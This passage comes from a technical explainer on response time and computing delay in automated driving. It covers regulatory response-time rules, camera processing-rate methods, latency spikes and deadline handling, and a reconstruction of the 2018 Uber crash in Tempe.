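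Together, these two rules limit how long a system that keeps only the minimum gap can take to respond. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car at 6 m/s², the automated car needs 5.8 m more to stop from 60 km/h. That leaves 20.9 m of the gap, which the automated car covers in 1.25 s at constant speed. At 20 km/h, the same calculation gives about 1.1 s.

The rule for vehicles that cut in is stricter. The system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that holds its speed if the time to collision is longer than

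closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. Slowing to the other vehicle's speed at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 m of that, which leaves 3.5 m, or 0.35 s, for the response.

This 0.35 s is less than the mean delay of about half a second on the Autoware vehicle described earlier, and that delay doesn't include the time its brakes take to respond. A system with that delay would react too late if it waited for the wheel to cross the line. But the rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before the crossing, so the system has at least 1.07 s in total. It can comply by predicting the lane change from the sideways movement, as long as it does not brake for every car that drifts within its own lane.

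An annex to the regulation describes two models of a competent and careful human driver for deciding which collisions are preventable. If the model driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated system has to avoid it too. The table compares the response times in the regulation.

| Rule or model | Time | Starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | 0.35 s | the front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking |
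| Model 1, car ahead brakes | 0.4 + 0.75 s | the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s² |
| Model 1, lane change | 0.4 + 0.75 s | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the lane centre |
| Model 2 | 0.75 s | the driver identifies the need to react |

In model 1, the driver needs 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 s to reach full force. The weaker braking during this build-up adds about as much stopping distance as another 0.3 s of delay.

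Model 2 calculates a safe distance much like the RSS formula, except that the following car doesn't accelerate during the response time. It assumes the car ahead can brake at 7 m/s². The model driver brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. When both cars drive at 20 m/s, the driver starts precautionary braking at gaps below about 40 m. At a gap of 30 m the driver brakes at 2.2 m/s², whereas RSS with a response time of 1 s would require 6 m/s².

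Any comparison between these figures and an automated car's response time depends on when each count starts. The simulated driver in model 2 receives the exact current positions, so it identifies the need to react without delay. A real system with a perception delay of 0.5 s identifies the same need half a second later. If its developers start counting only then, they could report a response time of 0.75 s when the car takes 1.25 s.

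A computer can react more slowly than one of these model drivers. The Autoware vehicle's mean delay of 522 ms, plus up to 300 ms for the brakes, comes to as much as about 0.8 s. That is shorter than model 1's reaction time but slightly longer than model 2's, and it does not include the time the sensors take to capture the scene.

The models are also imperfect benchmarks for human drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied them to 38 real near-crashes in which a vehicle had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where the drivers had avoided a collision. An approval authority that relied on this model would class those three crashes as unpreventable and could excuse an automated car for crashing in the same situations.

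### IEEE 2846 and the global rules of 2026

The engineering association IEEE (2022) published standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, for use in the safety models of automated driving systems. IEEE amended the standard in 2025. Its *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* adds guidance on finding suitable values for each type of scenario and road.

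The RSS formula assumes a value for the front car's hardest braking, b_f, which a standard can help developers choose. The response time, ρ, is a property of the automated car, so developers have to measure it for their own sensors, software and brakes.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. There are two legal texts because countries belong to different agreements. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

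Neither text automatically applies everywhere. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country in the agreement behind the global technical regulation has to start its own adoption process. UN Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July.

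The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the draft global regulation as built around a safety case rather than a single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A draft guidance text summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, and the guidance does not favour any one method.

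This gives manufacturers more freedom than the driver models in Regulation 157 do, and it makes their definitions more important. A response time could hide half a second of delay if the safety case doesn't specify whether it starts at the event, the capture or the detection. Some countries may add their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with additional, more detailed provisions.

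### How often each camera needs processing

If the distance is known, the same calculation can be reversed to find the longest safe delay. Hsiao and colleagues do this in Zhuyi, their method for calculating how often the software has to process each camera's images.

For each road user, Zhuyi adds up the distance the car covers while reacting and the distance it needs to brake. The total may be at most 90% of the available distance, and the car's final speed may be at most 90% of the other road user's. The method assumes that the car brakes at 4.9 m/s² or 10% harder than it is already braking, whichever is greater. It starts with a processing time of 1 s per image and shortens this in steps of 33 ms until both conditions hold.

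The reaction time includes the delay until the tracker confirms an object:

reaction time = l + 5 × (l − l₀)

where l is the processing time that Zhuyi is testing, l₀ is the system's current processing time, and 5 is the number of frames needed for confirmation. The table applies this to a car driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, with a current processing time of 33 ms. It leaves out the rounding to 33 ms steps.

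| Distance to the vehicle | Longest reaction time | Longest processing time | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.46 s | 0.44 s | 2.3 |
| 80 m | 1.56 s | 0.29 s | 3.5 |
| 60 m | 0.66 s | 0.14 s | 7.3 |
| 50 m | 0.21 s | 0.06 s | 16 |

The required rate rises steeply at short distances because braking alone takes 40.8 m. Below about 45 m, no processing rate is high enough to meet the conditions.

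Each camera needs the processing rate required by the most urgent road user in its field of view. If the prediction module gives several possible paths for a road user, Zhuyi calculates a tolerable processing time for each path and combines them. Hsiao and colleagues call the maximum of these times the most pessimistic choice, but the shortest time would be the cautious choice. The maximum would be cautious only if Zhuyi were combining processing rates instead of times.

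The Zhuyi paper reports tests of Zhuyi with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road. Each scenario was run at fixed rates between 1 and 30 images a second to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision. The table shows four of the scenarios. The last column gives the highest combined requirement for three cameras, as a share of the 90 images a second the software would process from them at full rate.

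| Scenario | Speed | Lowest safe rate | Zhuyi's estimates | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead swerves away from a stationary obstacle | 40 mph | 6 | 6.5–11.7 | 36% |
| Another car cuts in closely | 60 mph | 3 | 4.4–6.9 | 10% |
| Car 50 m ahead brakes to a stop | 70 mph | below 1 | 2–8 | 36% |
| Lane changes ahead and to the right | 40 mph | below 1 | 1 | 3% |

Zhuyi's estimates were above the lowest safe rate in all nine scenarios. The car could therefore use most of its computing power for other tasks, or slow down the side cameras when the front camera needs more. If a camera runs below its required rate, the software can raise the rate, switch off less important functions or activate a backup system. The calculation should take less than 2 ms.

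However, the braking-car scenario is less demanding than the RSS worst case. At 70 mph and a response time of 1 s, the RSS formula with the earlier braking values requires 63 m, so a gap of 50 m would be unsafe. The simulated car avoided the collision even at one image a second, but other combinations of braking and timing could be worse. Zhuyi relies on predicted paths, so it can also underestimate the required rate if they miss a sudden stop.

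Another weakness of the reaction-time formula is that it counts the confirmation delay only for processing time beyond the current value. If the system in the example already takes 0.2 s per image, the requirement at 60 m falls from 7.3 to 3.6 images a second. It would then pass the check at five images a second, although the same traffic required 7.3 when the system was running faster.

Zhuyi also converts the longest processing time into a rate, so 0.1 s becomes ten images a second. This conversion works if the software finishes one image before it starts the next and nothing else adds delay. The Sony Honda computer, with its 0.1 s cycle and 0.3 s delay, would meet a requirement of ten images a second but still exceed the 0.1 s limit. A safety check therefore has to measure the delay as well as the rate.

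Hsiao and colleagues leave perception errors, hidden areas and undetected road users to future work. In one of their scenarios, the side cameras had no road users in view, and Zhuyi allowed 1 s per image. If a cyclist entered the view just after a capture, the next image would come up to 1 s later, and at that rate the five images needed for confirmation would span another 4 s. The software can raise the rate once it detects the cyclist, but up to 1 s will already have passed. Each camera therefore needs a minimum rate, even when its view is empty, that depends on how quickly a road user could appear.

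## When the delay grows beyond what was planned for

The safe-distance formula protects the car only while the car's response time stays within the value developers chose. But the delay varies from frame to frame. On He and Shi's Autoware vehicle, perception took 281 ms on average but more than 396 ms in 5% of cases.

### Why some frames take longer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded more than 200 hours of driving by a Pony.ai test fleet. Perception accounted for 74% of the computing delay, mostly because of lidar processing. This processing took longest when obstacles were close and densely packed, because they reflect more laser pulses and so produce more points to process. Several times, a late lidar result forced a car to brake hard.

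Later stages slow down too. In *D3* (2022), Gog, Kalra and colleagues tested three object trackers in a simulator, and all three took longer as the number of road users rose. Prediction takes longer at higher speeds, because a fast car needs forecasts that reach further ahead. In recordings from Baidu's Apollo cars, the traffic-light detector's 99th-percentile running time was 3.3 times its mean. Its running time depends on which camera it uses and how many lights are in view. Even a Kalman filter's running time can vary. In a position estimator that uses cameras, it depends strongly on the number of visual features in the scene, according to *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021).

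Modules also share processors and memory, so a detector can take longer on an easy frame because another network is using them. Several of these causes act together at a crowded junction, so the delay tends to be longest where the car has the most road users to avoid.

### One slow frame delays the next ones

Suppose a detector receives a frame every 100 ms and normally needs 80 ms to process it, but one crowded frame takes 250 ms. The table shows the time from each frame's arrival to its result, in milliseconds.

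| Frame arrives at | 0 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame in order | 250 | 230 | 210 | 190 | 170 | 150 |
| Newest frame only | 250 | skipped | 130 | 110 | 90 | 80 |

After one slow frame, a detector that processes every frame catches up by only 20 ms per frame, so the next eight results are late. If it normally needs 95 ms per frame, it catches up by only 5 ms per frame, and the next thirty results are late. A computer that is almost fully loaded in ordinary traffic therefore takes seconds to recover from a single slow frame. In the first case, skipping to the newest frame reduces the number of late results from eight to three, but one frame is lost.

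A late result also delays modules that wait for several inputs. If the traffic-light result is 150 ms late, the planner waits for it even though the list of vehicles is ready. Developers can instead run every module on a fixed timetable that allows for the slowest cases. But reserving 330 ms for a step that averages 100 ms leaves 70% of the reserved time unused, and the car could have used that time to run a more accurate detector.

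### When compensation assumes the average delay

Suppose a tracker always assumes a delay of 100 ms, and one detection arrives after 330 ms. A car ahead at 20 m/s has moved 6.6 m since the capture, but the tracker adds only 2 m, so it places the detection 4.6 m too far back. With the noise values from the earlier filter examples, that error is about 13 standard deviations, and an outlier test would reject the detection. Without the test, a gain of 0.25 would pull a correct estimate back by 1.15 m. If only one detection in a hundred is this late, the problem would hardly show in the average error over a whole drive.

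A tracker that reads the capture time from each message avoids this mistake, but it still cannot forecast braking that began after the capture. At 20 m/s, the extra 0.23 s of delay therefore adds at least 4.6 m to the safe following distance, even with correct timestamps.

The more often the software runs, the rarer a slow result must be before developers can ignore it. At ten results a second, one result in a hundred means one every ten seconds. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for automotive computers, therefore scores driving tasks by the delay that 99.9% of results stay under. At that rate, one result would exceed this delay every 100 seconds on average. A stricter percentile would need far more runs to measure, since even 10,000 runs contain only about ten results beyond the 99.9% value. The 99.9% limit lets companies finish a test in about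 a day instead of weeks.

On an older NVIDIA V100 processor, the 99.9th-percentile delay was 100 ms for the benchmark's reference version of BEVFormer-tiny and 614 ms for UniAD, which covers perception, prediction and planning. Each model was timed on its own. In a car, several models share the hardware, and the sensors and middleware add more delay.

Slow results also cluster. Zhao and colleagues counted a timeout whenever lidar perception took longer than the 100 ms between scans. Timeouts occurred either a few times or more than 100 times in a row, and the longer runs lasted over ten seconds. A latency percentile is the same whether a hundred late results are spread over a day or occur in a row at one junction.

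### Driving with injected delay

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, measured how added delay affects driving in the CARLA simulator. They used networks that calculate steering, throttle and brake commands directly from one camera. To add delay, the software kept each old command in effect for a set time before applying the new one. Each network drove two routes in each of two towns, with no traffic, light traffic and heavier traffic, making 12 runs at each setting. Weng and Yun do not state the driving speeds. They also describe no compensation for the delay, and the networks calculated each command as if it would take effect immediately.

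The table gives the range across two versions of the network, each tested with full-size and reduced images, except in the 150 ms row, which shows only one version with full-size images.

| Injected delay | Completed routes (of 12) | Runs with a collision (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | 11–12 | 0–3 |
| 150 ms | 11 | 7 |
| 200 ms | 0–1 | 10–12 |

At 150 ms, 11 runs reached the end of the route although seven had collisions, because a car can collide and still finish. The car crossed lane markings about 67 times per route, compared with 10 at 100 ms. This fits the earlier steering example, in which a controller without compensation repeated its corrections and made the car weave from side to side.

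A low command rate may explain much of the sudden failure between 100 and 200 ms. From 100 ms upwards, Weng and Yun also lengthened the time between commands to match the delay. At 200 ms, the car received only five commands a second, and each one was 200 ms old when it took effect and 400 ms old when the next replaced it. In the *Beyond Planning* tests, producing five results a second and holding each command until the next was enough to make the driving score collapse at a latency of only 0.1 s.

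With 12 runs per setting, chance could explain why one configuration had collisions in two runs at 50 ms and another had them in three runs at 100 ms. The jump to 10 or more collisions is too large to be chance. But the threshold of about 150 ms is specific to these networks, routes and command rates. Khalil and Kwon's original steering network stayed on its simulated track with delays of up to about 350 ms, and He and Shi's vehicle drove with a mean delay of half a second. Forecasting the car's own motion, using a gentler controller or driving more slowly would change the threshold.

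### Skipping late work

The simplest response to overload is to do less work. Skipping a frame before processing it loses one observation. Terminating a task that is already running also wastes the computing time it has used, and can leave the car with no result. If a detector needs 120 ms for every frame in dense traffic and the software terminates it after 100 ms, the detector never finishes a frame. Without the limit, it would deliver about eight results a second, each 120 ms old. During one of the long runs of timeouts in the Pony.ai recordings, a strict limit could have left a car without new lidar results for more than ten seconds.

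Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System*, simulated two policies for handling late tasks on a chip that runs many networks at once. With strict deadlines, the software dropped late tasks and downstream modules reused the previous result. With soft deadlines, late tasks continued while downstream modules waited. Dropping tasks greatly shortened the delay of the remaining ones when the chip had too little capacity, but this advantage disappeared as capacity grew. They warn that dropping tasks can leave the car without a new control command or make downstream modules act on outdated data.

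A late module does not always make the final command late. Suppose four modules are allowed 25 ms each, for a total of 100 ms. If the detector takes 35 ms and the other three take 20 ms each, the command is ready after 95 ms. A strict limit on each module would have terminated the detector for no benefit. In one comparison, the system missed 6.0% of deadlines with soft limits and 8.1% with strict limits that reserved more time per task.

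*Work-in-Progress* takes the opposite approach for Autoware. It gives each part of the software between two queues its own deadline, and treats the whole system as safe if every part meets its deadline. This makes the timing much easier to analyse, but a part that finishes early can no longer make up for one that runs late. The designer also has to find suitable deadlines, and the proposal does not cover how.

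### Deadlines that follow the situation

The acceptable delay depends on the traffic, so Gog and colleagues' method, D3, changes the deadline while the car drives. In ERDOS, the software that implements D3, a central program sets the time allowed from sensor to command, based on the car's speed and the paths of nearby road users, and divides it among the modules. Each module then runs the most accurate version of its algorithm that normally finishes within its share.

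If a module still misses its deadline, ERDOS starts a backup function about 0.1 ms later. For example, the planner can release its previous plan, shifted to the car's present position. The next modules receive notice that the input is missing or late and can start without it. A planner might wait 30 ms for the traffic-light results and then plan with only the vehicles and pedestrians. This is safe only if the car treats a missing traffic-light result as unknown rather than green.

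A shorter deadline does not always help, because faster detectors recognize objects at shorter distances. Gog and colleagues compared a fast detector that recognized a pedestrian dummy at 40 m with a slower one that recognized it at 72 m. At 7 m/s, the car needed 7.7 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 m with the slow one. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead, the car stops in time only with the fast detector. At 17 m/s, the car needed 43.4 m to stop with the fast detector, more than the 40 m at which that detector recognized the dummy. With the slow detector, it would need about 52 m, well within the 72 m range.

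In a simulated test, a person stepped out from behind a truck into the path of a car driving at 12 m/s. The table lists the car's impact speed for each fixed deadline.

| Deadline | 125 ms | 200 ms | 250 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision speed | 5.2 m/s | no collision | 4.3 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 6.9 m/s |

The person was visible from 20 m away, but with the fastest setting the car recognized them only at 12 m. The car also avoided this collision with the changing deadline. At 13 m/s it hit the person with every setting, and its impact speed with the changing deadline was 8.7 m/s, slightly faster than with a fixed 200 ms deadline.

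Over 50 km of simulated driving, the car had 78 collisions with a fixed timetable, 36 when each module started as soon as its inputs arrived, 34 with the best fixed deadlines and 25 with changing deadlines. The headline reduction of 68% is relative to the fixed timetable. The reduction relative to the best fixed deadlines was 26%, which is a fairer measure of the benefit of changing deadlines. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so these collision rates do not represent ordinary driving.

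Gog and colleagues also report that the backup functions reduced missed end-to-end deadlines from 0.6% to zero, so a command was always ready on time, though some came from backup results. A backup that shifts the previous plan to the car's new position does not account for a pedestrian who appeared after the software calculated that plan.

### Smaller images and fewer frames

Weng and Yun's network can switch between two image sizes without loading a second model. Reduced images are faster to process but make distant traffic lights harder to recognize. In their test, the delay was 50 ms with reduced images and 100 ms with full-size ones. The car used reduced images by default and full-size images near traffic lights.

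| Images | Delay | Runs with a collision (of 12) | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reduced | 50 ms | 2 | 42 |
| Switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 | 15 |
| Always full-size | 100 ms | 1 | 14 |

Switching kept nearly all the benefit of the larger images. But the simulator signalled to the software when a traffic light was near, whereas a real car would need an accurate map and an accurate estimate of its position. The software also switched based on location, regardless of computing load. If a junction is so crowded that the computer is already falling behind, switching to larger images makes the delay worse.

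Software can also do less processing for less important sensors. According to the trade publication InfoQ, driving systems often lower the resolution or frame rate of the side sensors and prioritize the forward view on motorways, where the side views matter less than in cities. The drawback, as with Zhuyi, is that the system detects anything entering from the side later.

### Keeping critical tasks apart

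Isolation prevents a burst of work in one task from slowing down another. The chip in Zhang and colleagues' simulation has many small computing units, and the software can give more of them to a slow network. This requires moving the network's data, which pauses other tasks for hundreds of microseconds. These pauses add up because dozens of networks run up to 240 times a second.

Dividing the chip into eight separate areas cut the share of deadlines missed under heavy load from 23.5% to 7.8%. However, a busy area cannot use idle units in another, so more of the chip stood idle under lighter loads. Reserving capacity for tasks that were about to arrive did not reliably help. With eight areas under heavy load, it raised the share of missed deadlines to between 15.5% and 22.8%. These results come from simulated hardware and workloads, so a production chip could behave differently.

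Zhao and colleagues instead move modules between the main processor and the graphics processor. They calculate in advance which arrangement is fastest for each pattern of traffic, and the car switches when lidar perception keeps running late. In simulation, this cut the average computing delay by 35%. However, the car switches only after 100 timeouts in a row, by which time it has driven 100 m at 10 m/s. The timeouts in their recordings came either in short groups or in runs of more than 100, so a much lower threshold could probably have distinguished the two.

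### Inputs designed to slow perception down

Security researchers have shown that attackers can also cause overload deliberately, using inputs crafted to make perception software do far more work than usual. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that such inputs raised tracking time on a small NVIDIA computer from about 3 to 140 ms, and the 99th-percentile delay of the whole perception chain to 190.9 ms.

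Their defence limits how much work the tracker accepts per frame and removes suspicious tracks. It brought the tracking step back to 6 ms and the 99th-percentile delay to 48.8 ms. In normal use, it lowered the tracking accuracy score of 57 by about one point. A stricter setting lowered the score to below 15. The defence keeps the tracker on time but does not restore its accuracy under attack, which had fallen almost to zero. The car may therefore receive a list of objects that arrives on time but is mostly wrong, and a timing monitor alone would not detect this.

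*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes other defences, including special training and cleaning the images before detection. In one study, training raised a detector's rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. The paper also discusses an independent evaluation that casts doubt on how practical many of these attacks are. The four attacks it tested, all aimed at detectors, did not work across different detector versions, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a car uses.

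Limiting the work done per frame also helps in ordinary crowds, but a limit that suits average traffic can make the software discard real pedestrians in a dense scene. Separate limits for each module do not guarantee that the total delay stays within the planned amount, because several modules can reach their limits in the same frame.

### Slowing down and stopping

A car can also gain time by driving more slowly. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets the end-to-end deadline as a function of speed. For example, if a car can see 40 m ahead and brakes at 6 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m, which leaves 6.7 m, or 0.33 s, for the response. At 15 m/s, the car has 1.4 s to respond, more than four times as long.

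But slowing from 20 to 15 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 2.5 s and 44 m, which is farther than the car can see in this example. The car therefore has to slow down as it approaches a crowded area, before the delay rises. Slowing down too often holds up traffic and makes the car harder for drivers behind to anticipate.

If the delay has already risen, a simpler emergency-braking path can respond without waiting for the full processing chain. ERDOS, for example, can run a fast detector alongside an accurate one and use the fast result if the other is late. Unless the extra detector has its own hardware, it adds load when the system is already running late. A separate path from radar to the brakes would need even less computing. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 m. A path that responds in 0.2 s can start responding when the gap is 10.3 m, while one that needs 1 s has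 to start at 18.3 m. Starting later can give the other vehicle more time to turn out of the way, which reduces needless braking. But because the radar path would use little more than distance and closing speed, it would still brake for some harmless objects and miss some dangers from the side.

The last resort is a controlled stop. Gog and colleagues' central program can command the car to brake or pull over after several missed deadlines, or when the program misses its own deadline. Zhang and colleagues argue that an occasional missed deadline is acceptable because a separate function can stop the car in its path. This holds only if that function still works when the main computer is overloaded.

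The car also needs usable data while it stops, with at least a basic way to detect someone entering its path. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 5 s and 50 m, so a last plan that covers five seconds, like the one in the Sony Honda system, is just long enough. From 30 m/s, the stop takes 7.5 s, so the plan ends while the car is still moving at 10 m/s. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard for the traffic behind it.

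## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a tracker that lost its history

A car can react late even when its computers are fast enough. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs those seconds from the car's data.

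### The last 5.6 seconds

The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's sensors and software, was driving at about 20 m/s (45 mph) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg came from the left and had to cross the area where two left-turn lanes begin, then the left through lane, before reaching the car's lane. The table shows how the software classified her and what path it predicted. "Other" means an unknown object.

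| Time before impact | Distance left | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 76 m | vehicle | along the left through lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 74–52 m | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and left through lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | stationary |
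| 2.5 s | 48 m | bicycle | along the left through lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The distances are calculated from the recorded speeds. The NTSB gives two distances, 107 m at 5.6 s before impact and 74 m at 3.9 s, and the calculated values are 2 to 3 m longer.

Until 1.5 s before the impact, none of the predicted paths conflicted with the car's. The software then detected that the object was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it on the right. The plan was based on the object being stationary, but Herzberg was walking to the right, so the car would have steered towards the side she was heading for. Within 0.3 s, the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

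The software detected the danger 1.2 s before impact, but it was probably still predicting the wrong path. It treated bicycles as following their lane, so it would have predicted that Herzberg would ride ahead of the car rather than cross in front of it. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed mainly for a right turn at the next junction on its route.

### How a new class erased the old positions

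According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane, while an "other" object had no goal and was treated as stationary. The tracking history consisted of the places where the software had previously detected the object.

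The sensors continued to detect Herzberg until the crash, but whenever the software changed her class, it stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a new object. With only one position to work from, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

At 4.2 s, for example, the lidar had been detecting her for a second, and she had walked almost 2 m towards the car's lane in that time. The software then changed her class from "other" to "vehicle" and predicted that the vehicle would stay still. By 3.9 s it had a new history, but this covered only about half a metre of walking, not much more than the typical lidar error of 0.3 m in the earlier tracking examples.

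From 2.6 s to 1.5 s before impact, the software consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle while she walked almost 2 m to the right. It still predicted that the bicycle would follow the left lane, so the assumed goal apparently outweighed the observed movement. A stable but wrong classification could therefore have led to the same mistake even if the tracker had kept its history.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which cites the Tempe crash as motivation, proposes a rule with the same weakness. The rule requires the software to classify each new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. Uber's software would have failed this test, but a tracker that classified Herzberg as a vehicle throughout would have passed.

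Class changes are hard to avoid entirely. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a roadside tracker misclassified a cyclist as a pedestrian because the cyclist looked narrow when riding straight towards the lidar. The paper suggests using the most probable class over the object's whole history. Whatever class a tracker assigns, it should keep the object's past positions, as Autoware does when it runs its pedestrian and bicycle models in parallel.

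Uber's software had a pedestrian class, but it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, it could still predict that a pedestrian would cross there, but only from the observed speed and only if it classified the person as a pedestrian continuously, which it never did with Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported a broader limitation, that the software could classify people as pedestrians only near crosswalks.

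### What a constant-velocity track would have predicted

The NTSB's data allow a rough calculation of what the software could have predicted without any class. At 5.6 s, Herzberg was about 3.0 m from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 s, she had just entered the left through lane, which begins 6.0 m from that kerb according to the lane widths. She had therefore walked 3.0 m in 1.7 s, or about 1.75 m/s. At this speed, her distance from the kerb at the time of the impact would be

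6.0 + 1.75 × 3.9 = 12.8 m

The car's lane extended from 10.2 to 14.3 m, so a constant-velocity track would have predicted a collision course. The result also agrees with IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, which estimated that she had crossed roughly 42 feet (12.8 m) when the car hit her. By the same calculation, she entered the car's lane 1.5 s before impact, when the software recorded an object partly in that lane. Herzberg therefore seems to have walked at a nearly constant speed.

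A real tracker would have had to calculate her speed from noisy positions. The next table assumes that the tracker used only the first lidar position, at 5.2 s, and the latest one, each with a typical error of 0.3 m. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car before it reached her.

| Time before impact | History | Typical error of the predicted position | Distance left | Braking needed |
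|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 82 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 3.2 s | 2.0 s | 0.9 m | 62 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2.7 s | 2.5 s | 0.7 m | 52 m | 3.9 m/s² |

At 4.2 s, the predicted chance of a collision would already have been above 50%, although an error of 2 m is large for a lane about 4 m wide. A second later, the prediction would have been fairly reliable. Using all the positions in between would have reduced the error further.

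Gentle braking would have been enough at this stage. Braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² from 4.2 s before impact would have delayed the car's arrival by about 1.5 s, and Herzberg would have walked another 2.7 m in that time and left the car's lane. Pedestrians may stop to let a car pass, so a car that brakes for every possible crossing will often brake needlessly. But if Herzberg had stopped, the car could have released the brakes.

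### One second without braking

When the software detected the emergency, a second design decision delayed the response. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase, called jerk, to 5 m/s³. The software classed a situation as an emergency if the car could not avoid a collision within these limits. Within them, the car could stop from 20 m/s in about 42 m, so it would have had to start braking about 2.2 s before the impact. At that time, the software still predicted that the bicycle would stay in the left lane.

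In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, a practice Uber called action suppression. During this second, it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded during the delay. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent a collision, the car then braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

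For a real obstacle that stayed in the car's path, this almost ruled out emergency braking. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s toward an obstacle 28.6 m away. Ignoring the jerk limit, it would need to brake at 7 m/s² to stop in time. After a second at the same speed, the obstacle is 8.6 m away and stopping would take 23 m/s², far more than the roughly 9 m/s² that the police measured for this car and road. Hard braking after the wait was therefore possible mainly when the danger had eased by then.

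Uber told the NTSB that it had added the suppression because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. In a 2018 investigation based on internal documents and unnamed current and former employees, Business Insider quoted an email in which Uber engineers made a similar argument. They warned that emergency manoeuvres could endanger inattentive drivers nearby, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". Employees also said that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of branches for moving objects. Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows.

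The concern was reasonable. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking. Business Insider's sources also described pressure to make the ride smoother for a planned demonstration to the chief executive, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses would help with that too.

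During the one-second suppression, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m. The table shows estimates of what braking at up to 7 m/s² during that second would have achieved. The estimates leave out the brakes' response time.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| Full 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h |
| Building up at 20 m/s³ | 35 km/h |
| Building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit) | 51 km/h |
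| Actual crash | 63 km/h |

Removing only the one-second wait would have had a limited effect, because the jerk limit made the brakes take 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². Uber would have had to relax both restrictions to benefit fully from the last 1.2 s.

### Lost information rather than slow computing

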